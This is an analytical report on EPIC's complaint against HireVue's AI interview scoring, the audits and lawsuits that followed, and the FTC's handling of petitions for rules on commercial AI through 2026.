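The best evidence about HireVue's own product was its use of employers' top performers to build models. If an employer had mostly hired and promoted young men, such a model could score applicants higher for resembling young men. HireVue said it tested for such effects and corrected them. The method creates a risk of bias, but EPIC could not show how often HireVue's corrections failed.

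Much of the other evidence concerned different software. LexBlog's summary of the complaint mentions research in which facial analysis software rated Black faces as angrier than white ones. That research is a good reason to test HireVue's system for the same fault, but it doesn't show that the system had it.

EPIC also warned that software that scored eye contact, tone of voice and body language could penalize people with autism or Parkinson's disease. According to the National Law Review, EPIC raised a similar concern about blind and partially sighted applicants, whose eyes may move differently. EPIC based these concerns on how the software worked and had no test results for any of these groups. A later audit showed that HireVue did not have a good answer to the concerns either.

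### What EPIC asked for, and the FTC's silence

EPIC wanted an investigation and an order halting the scoring of applicants until HireVue made "substantial changes in business practices." It also wanted HireVue to publish the algorithms and criteria behind the scores. But EPIC also alleged that the algorithms were secret "even to HireVue itself, in some cases." If HireVue couldn't explain a model, publishing it would not tell an applicant why she had failed.

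Parker later told SHRM, the professional association for human resources staff, that HireVue could publish its algorithms but that this would not be helpful, because the company had thousands of customized models. He had an interest in saying so, but the woman applying for the sales job would have found her score and the main reasons for it more useful than the published algorithms.

An FTC spokeswoman told Bloomberg Law that the agency had received the complaint but declined to say more. The FTC has never announced an investigation, case or settlement involving HireVue. Its investigations are usually confidential, so it may have investigated privately. It issued no public ruling on the meaning of facial recognition or the legal weight of the OECD AI Principles.

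### Why HireVue stopped analyzing faces

On January 12, 2021, HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis. SHRM dated the change to March 2020, four months after EPIC's complaint. HireVue (2021) said only that it had removed visual analysis from all its "new assessments" early in 2020. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), HireVue was still removing facial features from older models in December 2020, as each came up for annual review. Some applicants may therefore have had their faces scored for months after March.

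EPIC (2021) reported the change under a headline describing HireVue as "Facing FTC Complaint From EPIC." HireVue's main explanation, given by its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, was that software had become so much better at analyzing language that non-verbal data no longer added much (Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*). But Parker acknowledged to Wired that the public outcry had played a part. Facial analysis "was adding some value for customers, but it wasn't worth the concern," he said.

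These explanations are compatible, because a company will give up a feature under fairly mild pressure if the feature brings it little benefit. It is harder to tell how much of the pressure came from EPIC. *HireVue's AI face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (Harwell, 2019) had drawn national attention to the company two weeks before the complaint, and an Illinois law on AI interviews took effect two months after it. EPIC's complaint probably contributed, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive.

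HireVue's estimates of how much facial expressions mattered seem to have fallen sharply between 2019 and 2021. In 2019, according to EPIC, the company said that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. In 2021, Zuloaga told Kahn that non-verbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

The two sets of figures probably measure different things. The first is a share of the score, while the second appears to be the improvement in prediction from adding non-verbal data to language data. That improvement can be tiny if both kinds of data carry mostly the same information. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely."

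Suppose, as a made-up example, that a score gives 80% of its weight to language and 20% to the face, and that these are the best possible weights for predicting job performance. Suppose also that the language and face measures have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, where 1 would be a perfect match. If language alone has a correlation of 0.500 with job performance, adding the face raises it to about 0.504, an improvement of less than 1%, even though the face makes up a fifth of the score.

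The older figure matters more for the applicant. When a fifth of her score comes from her face, an unusual expression could put her below the cutoff, even if the model's average accuracy would be almost the same without facial analysis. The newer figure also supports EPIC's unfairness claim in one respect, because it means facial analysis had very little benefit to weigh against any injury.

### The audits and their limits

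HireVue announced the change alongside the results of an outside audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues."

The main legal standard in the audit was the four-fifths rule, which compares the pass rates of different groups. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93. A ratio below 0.8 suggests that the test is harming the group with the lower pass rate. Equal pass rates are worth having, but a model could produce them while still choosing badly within each group.

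ORCAA examined only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. These scored general qualities such as adaptability, and HireVue checked the scores against psychometric tests and ratings by trained people. It did not examine custom assessments, which predicted results such as sales or performance reviews for a particular employer. EPIC's objection to models built on top performers applies mainly to the custom assessments, so ORCAA's audit largely did not address it.

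HireVue called the audited product "a representative use case," while ORCAA wrote that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. The auditors took HireVue's word that it had made the promised fixes. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), they did not examine the code or training data. Zuloaga said HireVue had not restricted their access. Brookings called the audit "highly limited" and said HireVue had misrepresented it.

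Still, ORCAA found a problem with how HireVue's software referred videos to human scorers. The software set aside about 5% of videos because they contained too little usable speech, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The company traced much of the gap to very short answers, such as "I don't know," which minority candidates gave more often. It closed the gap by having the algorithm score those answers too. This made the treatment more equal but removed a human review, a change that may or may not have been good for the candidates concerned.

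A second audit examined more directly whether the tests worked. Richard Landers, an industrial-organizational psychologist hired by HireVue, spent 18 hours attending meetings and reading documents before drafting his report. In the summary published as HireVue (2020), he judged the company's claims "generally justified" and found similar pass rates by race, gender and age. Across 20 studies covering 83,569 people, the average correlation between scores and outcomes such as job performance was 0.47. That is a respectable result, but Landers noted that HireVue had not described the outcomes in enough detail.

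Some of Landers's other findings support EPIC. He found no information on whether the emotional intelligence games gave consistent results, and HireVue had not checked its impulse-control game against any existing measure. HireVue offered applicants with disabilities accommodations or recommended another kind of assessment, and Landers wrote that it thereby "avoids making claims" about validity for them. EPIC's warning about autism and Parkinson's disease therefore remained untested.

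HireVue was still analyzing voices in February 2021, when Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tone were small factors and that the company was reviewing them for bias. HireVue's *Our Science* now says that the AI scores only the transcript of what a candidate says, not tone of voice. This removes one of EPIC's remaining objections. But an applicant with a strong accent or a speech impairment could still lose points if the software transcribes her words wrongly.

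### Later cases against HireVue

Job applicants eventually sued HireVue under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which individuals can enforce without the FTC. The act requires a company to get consent before it collects data such as a scan of someone's facial geometry. People who sue do not have to prove that the company deceived them or that they lost a job.

Kristen Deyerler filed a proposed class action against HireVue in January 2022. In February 2024 the court let most of the claims proceed, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview Platform*. Judge Jeremy Daniel rejected the claim that HireVue had profited from biometric data, because the applicants had alleged only that it sold software (Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Stuck With Proposed Illinois Biometric Data Class Action* (2024)).

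Three applicants dropped their claims against HireVue in a joint filing with the company on January 20, 2026, ending what appears to be the same case. Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reported that Daniel had refused to dismiss their revised complaint two months earlier. The applicants got much further than EPIC did at the FTC, but no court decided whether HireVue had broken the law.

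Other challenges to HireVue's interviews have relied on different laws. In 2023 an applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS over a HireVue interview under a Massachusetts ban on lie detector tests in hiring, and a federal judge allowed the case to continue. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a discrimination complaint in Colorado against HireVue and the software company Intuit. It represented a deaf Indigenous woman who had asked for human captioning in her video interview for a promotion at Intuit. HireVue denied the allegations and said Intuit had not used HireVue's AI scoring for the interview. The complaint raises a concern similar to EPIC's 2019 warning about disability, although it involves speech and captions rather than faces.

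### The law on AI interviews in 2026

The United States has no federal statute specifically on AI interviews, though ordinary discrimination law applies to them. Illinois acted first, and since January 2020 its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act has required employers to tell applicants about the AI, explain how it works and what characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. LexBlog pointed out that the act specified no penalties. The act entitles the sales applicant to a general explanation before the interview, but not to her score or the reasons for it afterward. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has also expressly prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

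Maryland passed a law in 2020 that requires employers to get an applicant's signed consent before using facial recognition to create a template of her face during an interview. The law defines facial recognition as technology for recognizing or persistently tracking people, which is close to what HireVue meant by the term. It might not cover software that only reads expressions.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. To prepare for it, HireVue hired DCI Consulting Group to test its algorithms for bias by race, gender and the two combined (HireVue, 2023). The required audits don't cover disability. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, do cover disability discrimination, including possible discrimination by tools that analyze facial expressions or tone of voice.

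The European Union has the strictest rules on emotion recognition. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment. HireVue's 2019 system, which used facial movements to judge how excited an applicant seemed about a task, would probably be illegal there. The ban generally wouldn't cover a system that scores only a transcript, because written words are not biometric data.

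## The 2020 petition for rules on AI in commerce

By the start of 2020, EPIC had asked the FTC to act against Universal Tennis and HireVue, and the agency had taken no public action against either. Even an order against HireVue would have bound only that company, so a competitor such as Talview, which also sold AI video interviews, could have kept scoring applicants in secret. On February 3, 2020, EPIC petitioned the FTC for a trade regulation rule, which would define unfair or deceptive uses of AI for a whole market. Rotenberg signed the petition with four colleagues.

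A rule would also make violations more expensive. According to EPIC's *FTC Rulemaking on Commercial Surveillance & Data Security*, the FTC usually can't collect civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5. But a company that breaks a rule, and knew or should have known it was doing so, faces a penalty for each violation. In 2022 the maximum was $46,517. If a company had secretly scored 10,000 applicants and each one counted as a separate violation, it could have owed about $465 million.

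### How the FTC makes a trade regulation rule

The procedure is called Magnuson-Moss, after the sponsors of a 1975 act of Congress. Before proposing a rule, the FTC needs reason to believe that the unfair or deceptive practices are "prevalent." It can point to orders it has already issued against such practices or, as EPIC did, to information that indicates a widespread pattern.

The rule on hidden fees, whose dates appear in the FTC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025), shows how long the steps take.

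| Step | What the FTC must do | The fees rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Describe the problem and invite comments | November 8, 2022 |
| Proposed rule | Notify Congress 30 days ahead, then publish the text, the reasons, any alternatives and a preliminary analysis of the effects | November 9, 2023 |
| Hearing | Hold one if anybody asks, with a chance to cross-examine and rebut | April 24, 2024 |
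| Final rule | Vote, and explain how common the practices are, why they are unfair or deceptive, and what the rule will do to the economy | January 10, 2025 |
| Start date | Wait at least 30 days after publication | May 12, 2025 |

The FTC needed two and a half years to make sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging show their full prices. A rule on AI would cover far more kinds of business and probably meet more opposition. The FTC also risks having a rule thrown out in court if it skips a step. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out its new rule on subscriptions because the agency had not done the preliminary analysis.

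### Fair notice and the LabMD case

EPIC argued that a rule would stop companies from claiming they had no fair notice of what the law required. LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, had raised that defense after the FTC accused it of failing to protect patients' data. The FTC had no general rule on what adequate data security meant, so LabMD could say it had no way of knowing its practices were illegal. A company that scores people in secret could make a similar argument, since Section 5 doesn't mention algorithms.

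EPIC's point is good, but the LabMD decision supports it only indirectly. The words EPIC quoted describe LabMD's defense, which the court did not rule on. The court threw out the FTC's order in 2018 for the related reason that it required a reasonable security program without telling LabMD specifically what to do or stop doing. A rule would solve either problem only if it were precise. A rule that merely required AI to be fair and transparent would leave companies guessing about as much as Section 5 does.

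### What EPIC alleged

EPIC accused businesses of making life-altering decisions with opaque tools, escaping accountability for them, failing to keep them free from bias, and profiling people in secret. These charges overlap because a person who can't see how a company scored her will struggle to hold the company accountable or detect bias. HireVue was the main example of opacity. EPIC also mentioned software that screens students' messages on school laptops, insurers that collect customers' health data, and the genetic profiles compiled by 23andMe.

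The charge about accountability centered on Clearview AI, which the *New York Times* had exposed about two weeks earlier. Clearview had collected billions of face images without consent and built an app that could identify a stranger from one photograph. Hundreds of law enforcement agencies were using the app before the public knew it existed. This is probably EPIC's best example under the unfairness test, because nobody can reasonably avoid a database they have never heard of. But transparency would not have done much about the harm. EPIC wrote that Clearview could never show benefits that outweighed the harm, which is an argument for a ban.

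EPIC cited Airbnb as an example of secret profiling. In 2017 Airbnb bought Trooly, which had a patent on software that scores how trustworthy a person is. According to the patent, the software could search social networks, blogs and databases for signs of drug use, sex work or crime, and could identify traits such as narcissism and "badness." But patents often describe more than the product can do, and EPIC admitted that whether and how Airbnb used each of these capabilities was secret.

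EPIC filed a separate complaint against Airbnb on February 26. It alleged both unfairness and a violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to *Trust in Trustworthiness Ratings?*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye. The act comes much closer to algorithmic transparency than Section 5 does, because it lets people see and dispute the files that reporting companies keep on them. EPIC argued that Airbnb's scores were consumer reports because they bear on a guest's character and reputation. Airbnb could answer that the act covers companies that supply reports to others, whereas it scored guests for its own use.

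### The White House guidance and the commissioners' speeches

In January 2020 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released draft guidance to federal agencies on regulating AI. Its ten principles included "Fairness and Non-Discrimination" and "Disclosure and Transparency." In its petition, EPIC told the FTC that the guidance required AI to be transparent, accountable and fair. But OMB addressed the draft to agencies, so a company could not violate it. OMB also told agencies to keep promoting innovation when they considered new rules. In March, EPIC (2020) advised OMB to require transparency and to add bans on secret profiling and unitary scoring, which suggests that the guidance was weaker than the petition had implied.

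EPIC also quoted all five FTC commissioners. Four of the quotations show only that the commissioners were thinking about AI or worried about bias. The fifth commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, had suggested in a speech ten days before the petition that a Magnuson-Moss rule might impose "requirements of transparency, accountability, and remedy." She called the procedure "slow and imperfect" and presented a rule as an option if Congress failed to act. She was the only commissioner openly interested in a rule, and EPIC needed three votes.

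### Did the evidence show a widespread pattern?

Much of EPIC's evidence concerned facial recognition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had tested software from most of the industry in 2019. It found that false positives, in which the software matches photographs of two different people, were up to 100 times more likely for a non-white person than for a white person. The ratio varied widely between products, and it doesn't measure how common the errors were. A hundredfold increase could be a rise from 1 error in 100,000 comparisons to 1 in 1,000.

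EPIC also cited an MIT and Stanford study of three commercial face-analysis products, which found error rates of 34.7% for dark-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men. EPIC did not explain that these were errors in guessing a person's gender. The 34.7% rate was the worst result among the three products. The study is good evidence that companies were selling software that worked much worse for some people, but weaker evidence about identification, which was what Clearview sold.

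In another case, EPIC got a detail wrong when it wrote that Amazon's Rekognition software had misidentified 28 members of Congress as "convicted criminals." The headline of the article it cited refers to mugshots, which police take of people they arrest, whether or not a court later convicts them.

The Pew Research Center found that majorities of Americans considered automated decision-making unacceptable for assessing criminal risk (56%), screening résumés (57%), analyzing job interviews (67%) and scoring consumers (68%). Respondents were judging the general idea of such tools, not the record of any particular one. The unfairness test depends on substantial injury, which an unpopular practice may not cause.

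The research firm Gartner put the share of organizations using AI at 37%, an increase of 270% in four years, which implies that about 10% used it at the start. This would count a company that uses AI to forecast demand along with one that uses it to reject job applicants. EPIC also cited a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly half of respondents said their organizations had built AI into a standard business process. The FTC has to find that unfair practices are prevalent, and neither survey establishes that, because both measure only how widely AI is used.

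EPIC had evidence of a pattern in facial recognition, where independent testers had found similar biases in many products. It had no comparable measurements for lending, insurance or hiring, which use different software and different data. The studies it cited on bias in criminal risk assessment mostly concerned decisions by courts and parole boards, though private companies had built some of the tools.

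The FTC didn't need proof to begin a rulemaking, and an advance notice is partly a way of collecting evidence. EPIC had probably shown enough to justify an advance notice on facial recognition or secret scoring, but it had not shown enough to support a rule on commercial AI in general.

### What the petition left out

EPIC offered no draft text for the rule. It asked the FTC to require "accountability, transparency, and fairness," but a trade regulation rule must define the forbidden practices "with specificity." The petition did not explain which AI systems the rule should cover or what a company would have to tell a rejected applicant. The FTC would have had to settle those questions before it could estimate the rule's cost.

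EPIC also overstated what the OECD AI Principles require. It told the FTC that both the Principles and the Universal Guidelines "strictly prohibit secret profiling." The Universal Guidelines do, but the OECD passage that EPIC quoted asks only that people be "aware of their interactions with AI systems." Airbnb could satisfy it by telling guests that software screens them, without mentioning that the software rates them for narcissism. The error was serious because the US government had endorsed the OECD Principles but not the Universal Guidelines.

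### The FTC's response, 2020 to 2022

An FTC spokeswoman confirmed on the day of filing that the agency had received the petition but declined to say more, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence, EPIC Petition Says* (2020). Federal law requires agencies to give prompt notice when they deny a petition for a rule but sets no deadline for deciding. EPIC's page on the case records no reply, and the FTC appears never to have formally granted or denied the petition.

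The FTC did publish advice for businesses. In April 2020 it told companies to explain to consumers why an algorithm had denied them something of value, which is close to what EPIC wanted. A year later it warned that selling or using racially biased algorithms violates the FTC Act. According to EPIC, the agency told companies to hold themselves accountable "or be ready for the FTC to do it for you." Such advice gives companies some notice of how the FTC reads the law, but it carries no penalties, and a later commission can drop it without going through the Magnuson-Moss steps.

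EPIC kept asking for a rule, and in October 2021 it joined a coalition of 44 groups that wanted the FTC to regulate abusive and discriminatory uses of data. Lina Khan chaired the agency by then. *From Privacy to the Data Economy* (Angel, 2026) traces her approach to data regulation to ideas that Commissioner Slaughter, whom EPIC had quoted, had been raising since 2019.

On August 11, 2022, the FTC issued an advance notice on "commercial surveillance," its term for the business of collecting, analyzing and profiting from information about people. Kelley Drye's *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking* reported that the commissioners split 3 to 2. The notice contained 95 questions, some on automated systems and discrimination. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), the FTC had not adopted a wholly new trade regulation rule in decades.

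In its *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), the FTC doubted that consent does much to protect people who have little choice but to accept a company's terms. This reasoning would help someone who has to take an AI interview or give up on the job. But AI was only one of many subjects in the notice, which also covered data security and children's privacy.

EPIC's comments, *Disrupting Data Abuse* (Baumohl, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022), ran to more than 200 pages and supplied much of the detail that the petition had lacked. Three of the petition's five signatories were among the ten authors, but Rotenberg was not. *Disrupting Data Abuse* called for the FTC to forbid companies to use an automated decision-making system until they had shown that it was effective, accurate and free from impermissible bias. Companies would also have to disclose the system's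 logic, factors, inputs and training data in terms people could understand. The comments sought outright bans on emotion recognition and on facial recognition that searches for one face among many.

Requiring companies to test their systems first would address the problem EPIC had faced with HireVue, which held nearly all the evidence about its own product. The requirement fits the legal standard for unfairness less well, because an untested system that happens to be accurate may not injure anyone. The FTC's best answer would be that a trade regulation rule may include requirements meant to prevent unfair practices, and that testing is one such requirement.

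Kelley Drye's lawyers predicted that such a broad notice was unlikely to produce a rule soon, and they were right. Observers still expected a proposed rule shortly in spring 2024, according to the Federalist Society's *Return of the National Nanny or Restoration of the Cop*, but the FTC never published one. Its September 2025 agenda listed a "potential" rule on commercial surveillance among those likely to affect small businesses. The equivalent list in its August 2026 *Regulatory Agenda* omits the rule. The agency seems not to have formally withdrawn the 2022 notice, but Angel writes that the proceeding "appears to be defunct," which is probably right.

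### "No appetite" for AI rules in 2026

On January 27, 2026, Chris Mufarrige, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's plans for new rules. *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (Coyer, 2026) notes that President Trump's AI Action Plan requires agencies to roll back rules and decisions that hinder AI innovation. The FTC had cited the plan a month earlier when it canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that the agency had accused of helping users write false product reviews.

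The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) gives a more general reason: Congress set up the agency as a "cop on the beat" to enforce the law, not to write its own rules. This is a policy preference, since the same document acknowledges that the agency can make trade regulation rules. Defeats in court may have strengthened that preference. In February 2026 the FTC removed or reversed three recent rules on subscriptions, car sales and agreements that stop workers from joining competitors, all of which judges had thrown out.

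The FTC is still considering some new rules. Three days after Mufarrige's remark, it sent the White House draft advance notices on rental housing fees and subscriptions. But it resists rules on AI more than rules in general. It is also rescinding a 2023 policy statement on biometric information, which covered technologies like Clearview's, because it says the statement discouraged innovation and went beyond existing law.

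Four days before Mufarrige spoke, the FTC had published a petition from an individual, Andrew Gonzalez, for a rule on AI and prices. *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Deceptive Pricing Architecture and Algorithmic Market Manipulation* (Gonzalez, 2025) asked that companies disclose when they use AI for "commercial profiling and price manipulation." In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the FTC said that it was publishing the petition under its rules of procedure and would not consider the merits until the comment period had closed.

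EPIC and 14 other organizations supported the petition in joint comments (Center for Democracy & Technology et al., 2026). They proposed wording for a rule and asked the FTC, as an alternative, to treat their comments as a separate petition. They also presented evidence of harm that was easier to measure than the harm EPIC had described in 2020. They cited an investigation of the grocery service Instacart that found prices for the same item differed between users by as much as 23%. The investigators estimated that this could cost a typical household about $1,200 a year. But Instacart called the practice price testing, and different prices do not prove that a company used personal data to set them.

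In July the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that an executive order had directed the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when developers change a system's output to comply with state law. The FTC said that steering a system in ways consumers don't expect may deceive them, even if the developer does so to comply with a state AI law. The agency had warned companies in 2021 that biased algorithms could break the law, and it now warned that some adjustments made to satisfy a state could too. EPIC (2026) filed comments citing its earlier criticism that the White House's AI framework protected companies instead of people.

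A second proposal, on August 19, came closer to what EPIC wanted. It concerned personalized pricing, in which a company uses personal data to charge each customer what it thinks they are willing to pay. Both sitting commissioners voted for it, and the FTC took comments until September 25, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*. Under the proposal, a company may violate Section 5 if it fails to disclose the practice, including the types of data it uses.

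This is a policy statement, though, not a trade regulation rule, and it authorizes no penalties of its own, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *Personalized Pricing Enters the FTC Section 5 Spotlight*. A shopper might learn that her personal data had affected a price, but she would have no right to challenge it, and the FTC would still have to bring a case against each company that kept its pricing secret.
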